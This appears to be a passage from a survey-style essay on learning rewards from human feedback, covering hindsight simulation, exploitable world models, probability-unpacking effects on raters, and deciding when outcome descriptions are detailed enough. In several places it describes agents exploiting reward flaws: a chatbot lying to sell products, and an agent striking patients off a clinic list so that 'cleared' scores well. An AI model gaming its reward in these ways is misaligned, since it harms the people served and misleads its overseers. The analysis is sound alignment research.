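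These are large differences, and the participants were real people. But they were shopping to meet assigned requirements instead of their own needs, and the chatbots' answers had been written in advance. More importantly, participants learned the true facts about the product after deciding. The study therefore tests what hindsight training did to a chatbot, but doesn't show how well people judge outcomes simulated by a world model.

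The training also affected answers on unrelated subjects. Llama-3-8B's average accuracy on a set of tests that check for made-up information was 0.44 before training on the shopping task, 0.43 after ordinary training and 0.50 after hindsight training.

### Does an inaccurate simulator still help?

Liang and colleagues claim that hindsight simulation works even with an inaccurate world model, because the model's errors don't depend on what the chatbot tells the customer. They tested this by replacing Llama-3.1-70B as the world model with Llama-2-7B, the same small model they were training as the chatbot. The true utility after training fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from ordinary training.

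The argument holds for random errors. Suppose the simulator is wrong about whether the television has 8K with probability e, whatever the chatbot has said. The lie then has an average hindsight value of

(1 − e) × (−1) + e × 1 = 2e − 1

This is below 0, the value of the honest answer, whenever e is less than 50%. With an error rate of 20%, the lie scores −0.6 instead of −1, and the chatbot can't reduce the penalty further by lying more persuasively. But engineers have to keep the conversation out of the simulator's input, as Liang and colleagues suggest for language models. Otherwise the simulator might repeat the chatbot's false claims.

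Systematic errors in the simulator are different, because training would favour messages that lead to purchases the simulator overrates. Suppose it always predicts that one brand's televisions have 8K when they don't. A chatbot that steers customers to that brand gets a hindsight value of up to 1, while the customers get −1. The chatbot's message changes what the customer buys, and so whether the error affects the feedback, even though it doesn't change the error itself. The experiment with the smaller world model is little evidence about this risk, because a price and eight features determine how good each purchase is.

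A simulator can more easily be wrong about a clinic. Suppose the world model predicts that appointments cure 85% of patients and three-minute phone calls cure 90%, perhaps because it learned from records that counted patients who never called back as cured. In reality, phone calls cure 50%. A rater who watches both simulations sees more healthy patients after the phone calls, and so sensibly prefers the calls. The simulation has replaced the rater's uncertainty about what happened to the patients with a false belief.

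An accurate prediction can still mislead people if the display leaves out something important. For example, the predicted video of the vault doesn't show that a thief has swapped the diamond for a fake. Showing people the simulation doesn't help unless it includes something the camera wouldn't record.

### Why planners exploit errors

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) precisely defines the problem with the phone calls. Two world models are exploitable if some policy π has a higher expected return than another policy π′ under one model and a lower expected return under the other. If one of the models is the real world, an agent that plans with the other may choose the worse policy, even if the rewards are entirely correct.

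The main theorem shows that this is nearly unavoidable when an agent has many policies to choose from. It applies to any set that contains a policy and all small adjustments to its action probabilities. On such a set, two world models either rank all policies identically or are exploitable, unless every policy is equally good under one of the models.

We can see why by considering small changes to a policy. Under each world model, the expected return rises fastest in some direction of change. If the two directions differ, some small change raises the return under one model and lowers it under the other, so the models rank the original and changed policies differently. If the directions agree everywhere, the rankings are the same. The theorem still applies if we consider only policies that are close to the best, so the problem isn't limited to bad policies.

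Many of these disagreements will be too small to matter. The researchers therefore also ask how large a reversal can be, meaning the largest ε for which each model prefers a different policy by at least ε. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the world model puts on the wrong next states after any action, and let H = 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many steps ahead the agent looks. With rewards between 0 and 1, rearranging their bound gives

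largest possible reversal = δH(H − 1) / (1 + δ(H − 1))

For a small δ, this limit is about δH², so looking ten times as far ahead allows a reversal about a hundred times as large. Suppose the world model misplaces at most 0.1% of the probability at each step. With γ = 0.9, the largest reversal is about 0.09, or about 1% of the highest possible return of 10. With γ = 0.99, it is about 9, or about 9% of the highest possible return of 100.

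This is a problem for hindsight simulation, because raters need long simulations to see delayed consequences, and small errors have more effect over a long horizon. The bound is a worst case, and the results cover only worlds with a finite number of states and actions. They show that a harmful reversal is possible, but not that a particular agent will find it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also points out, though, that a model can make accurate predictions and still rank some policies in the wrong order.

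### Repairing the simulator

A common defence is to make the agent avoid situations where the world model is uncertain. This limits what the agent can do, so *RENEW* proposes asking people to correct the model instead, by comparing two simulated clips and saying which is more realistic.

Raters' choices can depend on how the question is worded. Suppose one simulated agent solves a maze in three steps by walking through a wall, while another takes seven steps and goes round it. A rater asked which clip is better might choose the shorter route, and so reward the agent for exploiting the world model's error, but the same rater would choose the longer route if asked which is more realistic. Raters who judge simulated outcomes therefore need to judge separately whether an outcome would really happen and whether it would be good if it did.

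To learn from answers about realism, the method keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but replaces a clip's reward with the logarithm of its probability under the world model. For clips of a single step, the predicted chance of choosing A over B is then

p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

If the world model gives a probability of 0.2 to passing through the wall and 0.1 to stopping at it, it predicts that raters will find stopping more realistic only a third of the time. When raters nearly always choose stopping, training raises the probability of stopping relative to that of passing through.

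A trained world model already predicts most transitions correctly, so asking about random states wastes labels. RENEW trains several world models and asks mainly about states where their predictions disagree. In mazes on a 10 × 10 grid, the original models predicted 87.6% of transitions correctly. After 1,600 labels, accuracy was 93.2% with questions about random states and 97.2% with RENEW. In Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, questions about random states made the world model worse, while RENEW reduced its error by about a third.

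A program did the rating in these experiments instead of people. It compared each simulated step with the correct one and always chose the closer match, which made it much more reliable than a person would be. The researchers expect people to be good at spotting obvious violations of physics, such as objects that vanish or pass through walls, and they don't aim to correct subtler errors. The clinic's error is one of the subtler ones, because a simulated patient who recovers after a phone call looks as realistic as one who recovers after an appointment. To correct the cure rates, engineers would need to find out what happened to real patients.

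## How judgements change when detail is added

A rater who prefers "The clinic's waiting list is cleared" to "The list is halved" may change their mind after reading a fuller account. They may have learned something new, for example that the clinic cleared the list by striking patients off it. The wording may have drawn their attention to a possibility they already knew about. Or the change may be noise, and they would have answered differently the second time even without the added detail. New information is a good reason to trust the second answer more, but shifts of attention and noise are not.

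Shoppers rated the ordinary chatbot lower after learning what they had bought. They were responding to the new information, since asking a second time hardly changed the other chatbot's ratings.

We can estimate the effect of noise from the Bradley-Terry model. If a rater picks one option with probability p, two independent answers to the same question will differ with probability 2p(1 − p). This is about 6% when p is 0.97 and 48% when p is 0.6. On close calls, a reversal after adding detail is weak evidence that the detail changed the judgement, unless we know how often the rater reverses without added detail.

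### Naming the parts of an event

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler studied what happens when a description becomes more explicit but covers exactly the same event. In *Support Theory* (1994), they proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and that two descriptions of one event can get different probabilities. Each description has some support, s, which is the strength of the evidence for it as the person sees it. Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, write the judged probability of A, when the only alternative is B, as

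P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Suppose A can happen in two ways, A₁ and A₂. The theory then assumes that

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

Naming the two ways (psychologists call this "unpacking") therefore raises A's support or leaves it unchanged. Judging the two ways separately and adding the results can raise A's support further.

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford a short case about a 22-year-old actress with abdominal pain. Half the doctors estimated the probability of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a longer list that also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. "None of the above" got 50% on the short list, while the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" got a total of 69% on the long list. The average estimate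 for gastroenteritis was 31% on the short list and 16% on the long one.

The longer list may simply have reminded some doctors of appendicitis. The researchers also asked 52 expert doctors in Tel Aviv about a man who had just had a heart attack. Each doctor estimated the chance of one outcome. The averages were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living longer than that. These add up to 164% instead of 100%. Forgetting can't explain this result, because every doctor knows that a patient might live for another one to ten years. Naming that period must have made it more prominent. The doctors also knew that colleagues were judging other outcomes, so they had little reason to treat the question as a hint that its outcome was likely.

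People do not seem to overestimate whatever they are asked about. Redelmeier and colleagues tested this with 149 medical students, who read about the same patient. Half estimated his chance of surviving the hospital stay, and half estimated his chance of dying during it. The averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. The doctors' estimates therefore seem to have gone wrong because several outcomes were lumped together and unnamed. *Auditor Probability Judgments* similarly reports that experienced auditors judged a hypothesis more than twice as likely when it was split into four formally equivalent ones.

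More evidence doesn't necessarily make people's probability judgements more consistent. In an earlier experiment that Brenner and Koehler describe, people read about a murder with five suspects and judged how likely each was to be guilty. The five probabilities added up to more when the description implicated every suspect more strongly. To model this, the researchers multiply the combined support for the other four suspects by a weight w, which is below 1 when people discount them. If all five have equal support, each gets a probability of 1/(1 + 4w), so the total is 100% when w is 1, 132% when w is 0.7 and 167% when w is 0.5. Brenner and Koehler suggest that w falls when one suspect looks very likely to be guilty, because people then think less carefully about each of the others.

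### Why this breaks the averaging rule

Under Jeffrey's averaging rule, rewording a description shouldn't change its value as long as it still covers the same states. Suppose our rater reads that the clinic "either treated everyone or struck everyone off". If treatment has a support of 95 and striking off has 5, the rater is 95% sure of treatment and values the description at 8.5, more than the 5 for halving the list.

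Now suppose the report says that the clinic either treated everyone or struck everyone off "for missing a call, moving house, not returning a form or any other reason". This covers the same states. But if each of the four reasons gets a support of 5, striking off has 20 in total. The rater's confidence in treatment falls to 95/115, or 83%, and the description is now worth

0.83 × 10 + 0.17 × (−20) ≈ 4.8

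That is less than the value of "halved", so the preference reverses even though the rater has learned nothing about this clinic. These numbers are based on a strong unpacking effect. A weaker effect would still change the score, and the writer of the description could instead raise the score by listing several kinds of treatment.

No single set of probabilities fits both answers. Engineers who model the rater's beliefs with a matrix, as Lang and colleagues do, would therefore need a separate row for each wording, even when two wordings cover the same states.

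People who know little about a situation also tend to start by giving equal probability to each possibility the question names. A rater with no idea how clinics work might give treatment a probability of one half if the report names two possibilities and one third if it names three. Ding and Feldman repeated, with 603 Americans, four studies of this effect that were first published in 2003. Espinosa (2025), in *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing*, reports that the effect appeared in most of the scenarios but was usually weaker than in the original work. Two of the measured effects were indistinguishable from zero.

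### Examples that lower the estimate

Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, found that unpacking can lower a judged probability, which support theory in its original form doesn't allow. They asked 162 students questions such as how likely it was that Sarah, a happy eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals, hates some types of pets. Some students read a version that named a likely example, "tarantulas or some other types of pets". Others read one that named an unlikely example, horses. Two more groups answered the plain question after spending a minute memorising a list of words that included one of the examples.

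| Version of the question | Average judgement |
|---|---|
| No example | 56.2 |
| Likely example in the question | 57.3 |
| Unlikely example in the question | 44.6 |
| Likely example memorised beforehand | 55.1 |
| Unlikely example memorised beforehand | 55.0 |

Only the unlikely example in the question made a clear difference. The researchers think people judge a category by its typical members. Most students would have thought of something like a tarantula anyway, so naming it added little. Naming horses made them consider a case in which the statement was probably false. Having the word fresh in memory wasn't enough, so the effect seems to come from what people thought they were judging. The study had only seven usable questions, and the results were less clear when analysed question by question. But *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* (Sloman, Rottenstreich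 and colleagues, 2004) also found no effect for typical examples and a negative effect for atypical ones.

The variety of the examples in a description also affects judgements. Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Pillai, in *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, ran four experiments with 1,115 people. One question was how likely an Italian businessman was to travel to a European city in the next month. Overall, people gave higher probabilities when the examples were varied, such as Warsaw, Marseilles and Helsinki, than when they were similar, such as Warsaw, Budapest and Prague. The researchers had matched the examples for how typical and how likely they were. Similar examples might lead people to recall fewer other cities. They might also lead people to think the question is only about Eastern Europe, which would make a lower answer reasonable.

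Detail can also make an event harder to think about. In six studies, Redden and Frederick (2011, *Unpacking Unpacking*) found that unpacking an event often made it seem less likely, especially when people could already bring the details to mind easily. They attribute this to people treating a complicated description as a sign that the event is improbable.

A change in the average may also come from only a few people. Earlier experiments had found that people judge an outcome less likely after learning the probability of every route to it. In *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024) reanalysed the data and found that a small group who gave extremely low answers had caused much of the effect. Such a group might affect a reward model less than the averages suggest, because each comparison counts equally, however extreme the opinion behind it.

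In the clinic example, these results mean that mentioning unreturned forms won't necessarily make a rater more suspicious. If the rater then thinks only of that explanation and finds it far-fetched, they may become more confident that the clinic treated its patients.

### From probabilities to decisions

Changes in wording can affect decisions as well as estimates. Redelmeier and colleagues described a woman with a fever and headache to 148 medical students. All of them read that many diagnoses were possible, but one version named only sinusitis, while the other also named four more serious conditions. Of the students who read the first version, 20% recommended a brain scan, compared with 32% of those who read the second.

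Random assignment makes noise an unlikely explanation for the gap, but the study doesn't show how many students the wording would have swayed. If it only made students more likely to order a scan, it would have swayed 12% of them. If it would have made some students less likely to order one, the share could be as high as 52%. The study also can't fully separate the effect of attention from that of information, because a student could reasonably have taken the list of serious conditions as a hint from someone who knew the case.

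Kostopoulou and Schwartz (2021), in *To unpack or not?*, found a similar effect on people's intentions early in the COVID-19 pandemic. They surveyed 2,087 people in Britain and the United States about the message "Most people will experience only mild symptoms". Participants were more willing to practise social distancing when the message listed six symptoms as examples. They had just rated all six for severity, so they already knew of the symptoms, but the list told them what the message meant by "mild", which they might have found alarming.

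Neither study shows which wording led to better decisions. Spending predictions are easier to check, because people can later report what they spent. *Bigger Not Better* (2014) describes four studies in which people predicted their spending for a week, a weekend, a holiday or a particular event. Listing the expenses in detail raised their predictions every time. This removed the bias when people had been underestimating, but made predictions too high when they had been accurate on average. A more detailed description therefore doesn't always lead to a more accurate judgement, even when people supply the details themselves.

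Most of this research concerns judgements of how likely something is, but raters also judge how good it is. The amount of detail may matter less for that second kind of judgement. Horsham, Haydock-Symonds and colleagues (2025) replicated work from 2007 in *Does learning more about others impact liking them?* and found no sign that the number of traits people knew about someone affected how much they liked them. The correlations ranged from −0.05 to 0.06, compared with −0.43 to −0.005 in the original work. A single undesirable trait can still matter a great deal.

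### Asking raters for more detailed answers

Engineers can also keep the same description and ask raters for more detailed answers. A rater might score a picture's realism, brightness and fit to the request separately, instead of giving it one overall score. In *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested whether such fine-grained feedback produces better reward models for image generators.

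The researchers used about 5,000 generated images. Nine people had rated each image from 1 to 4 for a particular use, such as a phone background or a T-shirt, and the researchers averaged these ratings into one score. One reward model learned to predict that score directly. The others first predicted up to twelve attributes, eight for image quality and four for how well the picture matched the prompt, and combined them in a weighted sum. The attribute labels came from AI models, not people.

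The direct model predicted the human scores better and was also cheaper, assuming that every label costs the same. Collins and colleagues then used each model to select its top-rated images from a generated set, and asked people to compare the selections. People preferred the direct model's choice in 25.6% of votes and the attribute model's in 24.9%, and were unsure in the other 49.5%. The advantage the direct model had in predicting scores almost disappeared in this comparison.

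When the researchers asked about one attribute at a time, people were often even less sure. They couldn't say which picture was more disturbing in 83% of votes, or which was funnier in 99%. The high rate of "unsure" votes suggests that many of these pairs were closely matched, and we should expect noisy answers about such pairs. An overall comparison took 53 seconds on average, while the eight attribute comparisons took about 186 seconds in total.

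The attributes may not have helped because the AI labels didn't match what people would have said, because a weighted sum is too simple, or because the researchers picked the wrong attributes. To examine the last possibility, they ran a second experiment that defined a good picture artificially, using a fixed rule based on whether the image was photorealistic, visually compelling and chaotic. This time, a reward model trained on those three attributes beat the direct one. Adding the other five quality attributes made little difference, but a model trained only on those five did far worse.

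This second experiment resembles the clinic case because a reward model that scores pictures through a list of attributes can't use anything missing from the list. The list acts as a coarse description, even though the model receives the whole picture. If the attributes for clinic reports were the length of the waiting list, the cost and the time taken, the model would never learn that treatment matters, however many ratings of those three it received. The car-racing experiments in which raters gave safety reasons for their choices avoided this problem because the researchers already knew that safety mattered.

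### Asking which features mattered

In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024), raters name the important features themselves. In the main example, a person compares two mushrooms that differ in colour, shape, weight and other features, and says which mushroom they prefer overall, which they prefer on each feature, and which features mattered to the choice.

The method assumes that the features a person leaves out didn't matter. Suppose two mushrooms have feature values (0, 1) and (10, 2), and the person prefers the first because of its first feature. The method swaps the mushrooms' second features and adds a training example in which (0, 2) beats (10, 1). If the person leaves out four features on which the mushrooms differ, one answer can produce up to 15 extra examples. The reward model is a weighted sum of features, and its training loss gives equal weight to comparisons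 of whole mushrooms and comparisons of single features.

In simulations, this method learned accurate rewards from fewer comparisons than ordinary preference learning. The advantage was greatest when only one of the six features mattered. The method also did better on a flight-booking task, where a language model identified the important features from descriptions that people had written.

Peng and colleagues then divided 36 people into three groups of 12. One group only compared mushrooms, another also compared single features, and the third also described what mattered. The third group's answers again led to the best reward models. That group did not take significantly longer than the one that only compared mushrooms, though with groups this small the study could easily have missed a difference.

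But the participants used a scoring formula the researchers had taught them to calculate how tasty each mushroom was, rather than expressing their own tastes. The study shows that people can report which parts of a formula they used, but they may be worse at identifying what drives their own preferences. Using a formula also removes most of the effects of attention found in the psychology experiments, since participants knew exactly what to look at.

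People may also leave out a feature because it seems too obvious to mention. Suppose a clinic manager reads one report in which the clinic treated everyone on the list, and another in which it struck off half the patients and left the rest waiting. The manager prefers the first because "the whole list is cleared." If the method treats how patients left the list as irrelevant, it will swap treatment and striking off in both reports, and add an example in which striking everyone off beats treating half and leaving the rest waiting. By the manager's own values, the preferred outcome in that example is worth −20 and the other is worth 5. Asking directly whether treating patients is better than striking them off would produce evidence against this mistake, but only if the engineers had thought to include that feature.

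## Deciding when a description is detailed enough

The clinic manager left out how patients came off the list because it seemed too obvious to mention, and one direct question would have prevented the mistake. But engineers can't ask about everything, because extra detail takes time to write and read, and it can sway raters merely by naming more possibilities. Engineers need to know when a description is detailed enough for an agent to act on the rater's choice, and which detail to add when it isn't.

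### The gap and the spread

Suppose the agent shares the rater's values but not the rater's beliefs about what lies behind each description. It will still rank two descriptions as the rater does if the difference in beliefs is too small to close the gap in value. For each description, this depends on two numbers:

- The spread, w, is the value of the best detailed state under the description minus the value of the worst.
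- The distance, δ, is the total variation distance between the rater's probabilities and the agent's. It is the amount of probability we would have to move to turn one set of beliefs into the other.

δ(D) = ½ Σ |P_rater(s | D) − P_agent(s | D)|

Moving probability from one state to another changes the average value by at most the spread for each unit moved. The rater may therefore overvalue the preferred description C by up to w(C)δ(C) and undervalue the other, H, by up to w(H)δ(H). If V is the rater's value, the ranking is safe when

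V(C) − V(H) > w(C)δ(C) + w(H)δ(H)

The underlying inequality is well known, and *On the Robustness of Mechanism Design under Total Variation Distance* (2023) proves a version of it for auctions and similar schemes. To prove it, we can draw one state from each set of probabilities, linking the draws so that they differ with probability δ. The two values differ only if the draws differ, and then by at most the spread w, so the averages differ by at most wδ.

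At the clinic the gap is 8.5 − 5 = 3.5. "Halved" covers one state, so its spread is 0, while "cleared" has a spread of 30. The ranking is safe if 30δ is less than 3.5, which means δ must be below about 11.7 percentage points. The rater's probability of treatment is 95%, so the agent's must be above about 83%, the same five-sixths at which the ranking reversed when we compared the averages directly. If the agent makes treatment 50% likely, 30δ is 13.5 and the ranking fails.

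Uncertainty about the other description reduces the margin. Suppose "halved" might also mean that the clinic had given everyone still waiting a firm date, an outcome worth 7 instead of 5. If the rater never considers this possibility and the agent thinks it 50% likely, "halved" adds (7 − 5) × 0.5 = 1 to the right-hand side. Treatment then has to be more than about 87% likely.

The gap and the spread have to be in the same units. This is difficult if the scores come from votes, because near-unanimous votes can't measure a gap as large as 30. Engineers can avoid this problem by asking the rater how likely treatment would have to be for them to prefer clearing the list to halving it. Our rater would answer five-sixths, whatever they believed about real clinics, and engineers could compare that figure with the probability of treatment in the agent's world model.

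With more than two states, the test can be too strict. Suppose the rater also gives a 1% chance to a very good way of clearing the list, worth 40, reducing the chance of ordinary treatment to 94%. The gap rises to 3.8 and the spread to 60, so the test allows a distance of only 6.3 points. But most of the rater's probability is on a state worth 10, and moving one percentage point from there to the state worth −20 lowers the average by 0.3, rather than the 0.6 used in the test. *Computing lower expectations with respect to total variation distance and chi-squared divergence* (2026) finds the exact lowest average within a given distance by moving probability to the worst state. In this example, taking probability from the best states first shows that the ranking holds up to a distance of 11.7 points.

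The agent's world model may be wrong too. If it puts the probability of treatment at 90% but could be off by 10 points, the rater's estimate could be 15 points from the true probability, and the ranking is no longer guaranteed to be right. But *Bayesian Networks, Total Variation and Robustness* (2018) shows that, in models linking many variables, the effect of misjudging one variable on another shrinks exponentially with the number of steps between them. An error about something many steps from treatment, such as the clinic's telephone system, might therefore hardly affect the ranking.

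### When the agent chooses the details

The test assumes that the agent's probabilities describe something it can't control. An agent that runs the clinic can decide whether to treat patients or strike them off the list, so the probability of treatment could be anything from 0 to 100%, depending on its plan. If its score depends only on the word "cleared", it has no reason to prefer treating them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's argument implies that it has a reason to prefer striking them off if treatment uses resources that could raise its score elsewhere.

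In that case, only the worst state the agent might bring about matters. "Cleared" ranks safely above "halved" only if the worst way of clearing the list is better than the best way of halving it. Here it isn't, because the worst way of clearing the list has a value of −20 and the best way of halving it has a value of 5.

Weak optimisation can hide this problem. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) gives an example in which the agent's objective is highest in the state where human value is lowest. It uses the Boltzmann distribution, which gives each state a probability proportional to e^(k × score), where a higher k means stronger optimisation. At low values of k the probabilities fluctuate, but as k rises, all the probability eventually concentrates on the state people like least. The clinic's two plans had apparent returns of 7.8 for treating patients and 8.5 for striking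 them off, so under the same formula the agent strikes everyone off 67% of the time when k is 1 and 97% when k is 5.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* also finds conditions under which catastrophic objectives exist even though the agent cares about all the same attributes as people. Mentioning every attribute in the descriptions therefore does not rule out a catastrophic objective, because the reward model can still combine the attributes wrongly.

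The worst-state rule is hard to apply strictly because almost any description fits some dreadful state. For example, "The clinic has treated everyone" fits a state in which the clinic also sold their medical records. If engineers counted every conceivable state, no ranking would pass, so they have to judge which states the agent could bring about and what might lead it to do so. A law, a locked database or a second signature can reduce the number of states they need to count as effectively as a longer description can.

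### Splitting "cleared" by cause

One extra clause repairs the example:

| Description | Value | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| "The clinic has cleared the list by treating everyone" | 10 | 0 |
| "The clinic has cleared the list by striking everyone off" | −20 | 0 |
| "The list is halved" | 5 | 0 |

Each description now covers a single value, so the rater's beliefs about clinics no longer affect the ranking. The agent can score a plan by applying its own probabilities to the new descriptions. If it thinks a plan for clearing the list has a 50% chance of ending in treatment, it values the plan at −5 and halves the list instead. If it can choose how to clear the list, it treats the patients.

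Other splits would help much less. "Cleared on a Tuesday" and "cleared on another day" would both keep a spread of 30. Splitting by who cleared the list is better, since our rater believed that the clinic's own staff always treat patients and that a contractor does so 75% of the time. But both descriptions would still cover both states. "Cleared by staff" is better than "halved" only if staff really treat patients more than 83% of the time, so the split helps only to the extent that the rater is right about staff.

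Engineers don't have to remove the whole spread, because a description can be detailed enough for one decision even if it is too coarse for another. If careful treatment is worth 11 and hurried treatment 7, "cleared by treating everyone" has a spread of 4. But even hurried treatment is better than a halved list, so different beliefs about how carefully patients were treated can't reverse that ranking. They could reverse a comparison with "the clinic has treated 90% of the list carefully", if the rater values that at 9.

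### What more detail is worth

Reinforcement learning researchers similarly judge a simplified set of states by how much return an agent loses when its policy can depend only on those states. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls this value loss. A good simplification should also be easy to find and make planning or learning faster.

Before anyone adds a detail, its benefit is uncertain. Poh and Horvitz (1993), in *Reasoning about the Value of Decision-Model Refinement*, propose estimating it in advance. Let μₖ be the expected utility that option k will turn out to have after the refinement. The expected value of refinement is

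EVR = E[maxₖ μₖ] − maxₖ E[μₖ]

The value of refining a description is the average result of refining it and then choosing the best option, minus the result of choosing now. So refinement is worth something only if it might change the choice.

Their example is a party that the host can hold outdoors or indoors. There is a 40% chance of rain, and the host considers splitting "rain" into a downpour and a drizzle, each with a 20% chance. The host hasn't yet thought carefully about the new outcomes, so some of the utilities are rough estimates:

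| Location | Downpour (20%) | Drizzle (20%) | Sunshine (60%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoors | 0 | 0.10 ± 0.05 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Indoors | 0.72 ± 0.05 | 0.62 ± 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.61 |

Every value within a range is equally likely. Without further thought, the host would hold the party outdoors. After settling the three estimates, the host will find that an outdoor party is worth between 0.61 and 0.63, and an indoor party between 0.59 and 0.63.

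To find the value of the split, we need the average amount by which indoors might beat outdoors, counting 0 when it doesn't. The difference is −0.01 plus three independent errors, each between −0.01 and 0.01. Indoors wins if the errors add up to more than 0.01, which has a probability of one in six. When it wins, its average lead is 0.005. The split is therefore worth

0.005 / 6 ≈ 0.0008

Poh and Horvitz report a gain of 0.3008, which is impossible because the host already expects 0.62 and neither option can be worth more than 0.63. Their integral should come to 0.6208, not the printed 0.9208, which makes the gain 0.0008.

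They also consider adding a porch as a third location, with an expected utility of 0.614. They value this at 0.0057, but they calculated that from a distribution two and a half times as wide as their estimates imply. With the right width, the porch is worth about 0.0011. In a simpler version without the split, the host thinks the chance of rain is between 30% and 50%. Determining it exactly is worth about 0.02, more than 20 times as much as distinguishing a downpour from a drizzle, so a better estimate of an ordinary probability can matter much more than a vivid distinction.

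Poh and Horvitz subtract from this value the cost of making the refinement and solving the more complicated problem. They suggest a greedy rule: estimate the net value of each available refinement, carry out the best one, and repeat until none has a positive net value. The rule can stop too early if two refinements are useful only together, so they also suggest looking two steps ahead when no single step seems worthwhile. ReQueST similarly searches for informative clips, so that people spend their time where their answers are likely to matter.

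Their method needs probabilities for how each refinement will turn out, and these can be badly misleading, as in the clinic example. The trusting rater values "cleared" at 8.5 and "cleared by treating everyone" at 10, so specifying the cause seems to be worth 1.5. But if the agent can treat everyone and would otherwise strike them all off, specifying the cause improves the result from −20 to 10, a gain 20 times as large. The rater's estimate is too low because it relies on a belief about the cause, which the extra clause would make unnecessary. Engineers should therefore calculate the value using the agent's options and probabilities as well as the rater's.

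### Refining one's own values

The host and the rater both know which distinction they are considering. People can also benefit from thinking further without knowing what they will discover. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, prove a theorem about this in Jeffrey's framework. It is a counterpart, for people who are unsure about their own values, to the statistician I. J. Good's 1967 result that free evidence can't lower a rational person's expected utility, given some conditions.

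Take an option A that someone currently considers best. They split it into two more specific options, which turn out to have values u₁ and u₂. Let q be the probability they then give to the first, supposing that they carry out A. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- **Reflection:** the current value of A equals the expected value of qu₁ + (1 − q)u₂. The person doesn't expect further thought to make A look better or worse on average.
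- **Real uncertainty:** there is some chance that u₁ and u₂ will differ.
- **Freedom to choose:** after the split, the person can pick either of the specific options.

Under these assumptions, the expected value of the best option goes up. The larger of two numbers is never less than their weighted average, and is greater whenever the numbers differ and both have some weight. By reflection, that average is the value the person started with.

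For example, suppose a rater values clearing the list at 8.5 and thinks there is an even chance that further thought will make no difference. Otherwise, it will reveal two versions, one worth 10 with 95% probability and one worth −20 with 5% probability. The average is 8.5 either way, but the best version is worth 8.5 in the first case and 10 in the second. Further thought is therefore worth 0.75 in expectation.

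If each refinement has the same cost and is expected to help less than the one before, the best policy is to stop when the next refinement's expected gain is less than its cost. With expected gains of 1.5, 0.6 and 0.2, and a cost of 0.5 each, the person should stop after two, for an expected net gain of 1.1. Assuming that gains fall steadily is convenient but doubtful, since refinements that help only in pairs violate this assumption.

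Refinement may also help people whose values have no common scale, such as the doctor who refuses to weigh abandoned patients against a shorter list. Suppose clearing the list is better for speed and halving it is better for each patient's care. Splitting "clear the list" might reveal a version, perhaps with borrowed nurses, that is better on both counts. The doctor could choose it without deciding how much speed is worth. London and Mohseni show that finding such a version has a positive probability if the person's uncertainty leaves room for one, but it isn't guaranteed.

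The third assumption matters most for reward learning, because the agent chooses the details. If the rater thinks of the distinction but the form still offers only "cleared", the agent can pick either version. The rater gains nothing if the agent picks versions in the proportions the rater expected, and loses 28.5 if the agent strikes everyone off. The rater benefits only if the descriptions used to score the agent include the distinction.

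Another party's choice is not always harmful. In London and Mohseni's example, an arborist and a baker want the same rare orange. When they consider how to divide it, they find that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. The general result for games of pure conflict assumes that the players know each other's beliefs and that the details might suit both of them. The result does not hold if they are certain that any gain for one will remain a loss for the other, as in chess.

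The theorem also concerns what people themselves expect. Suppose a rater values "cleared" at 10 but has never imagined that a clinic might strike patients off, and would lower the value if they thought of it. An observer could predict this change but the rater can't, so the rater may meet the reflection condition and still be badly wrong.

### Distinctions nobody has thought of

A rater who is unaware of a distinction can't estimate what it is worth. *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness* (Dietrich, 2018) separates two ways in which awareness can fall short. Someone's list of possibilities may have a gap, as when a planner choosing a site for a nuclear power plant never considers a tsunami. Or the list may be too coarse, as when the planner considers a tsunami but not which direction it would come from. Someone may also be unaware of a possibility because they overlooked it, as a cook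 might forget to ask how salty a dish will be, or because they can't imagine it, like a flavour they have never tasted.

Dietrich points out that it is hard to see how people could apply Jeffrey's averaging rule to a coarse outcome if they are unaware of its parts. In Dietrich's theory, people can revise their utilities when their awareness changes. Without such revision, a reward model would keep the score people gave "cleared" before anyone had thought of striking patients off.

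Steele and Stefánsson give a historical example in *Beyond Uncertainty*. In the 1920s, Australia released a moth to eat an invasive cactus, the prickly pear. A simple analysis would consider only two possibilities, that the moth eats the cactus or that it doesn't, and would miss the possibility that the moth itself becomes a pest. Calculating more carefully with the same two possibilities wouldn't have revealed that danger. The release succeeded, but some similar introductions did not.

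People can predict that they have missed something without knowing what it is. In *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, Steele and Stefánsson (2022) propose adding a catch-all possibility, "??", and giving it an expected value. To estimate that value, people should ask how a more aware version of themselves, with the same basic preferences, would judge the outcome. They can also look at how similar decisions turned out.

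Suppose that, in past audits, 8% of cleared lists involved something nobody had considered, and that these cases were worth −10 on average. The rater could then value "cleared" at

0.92 × 8.5 + 0.08 × (−10) ≈ 7.0

This is still above 5. The ranking would reverse if surprises of this kind made up more than about 19% of cases. Grant and Quiggin, two economists whom Steele and Stefánsson discuss, assume that surprises are always bad. Steele and Stefánsson would let the estimate depend on the kind of decision, since in some fields surprises are as often good as bad.

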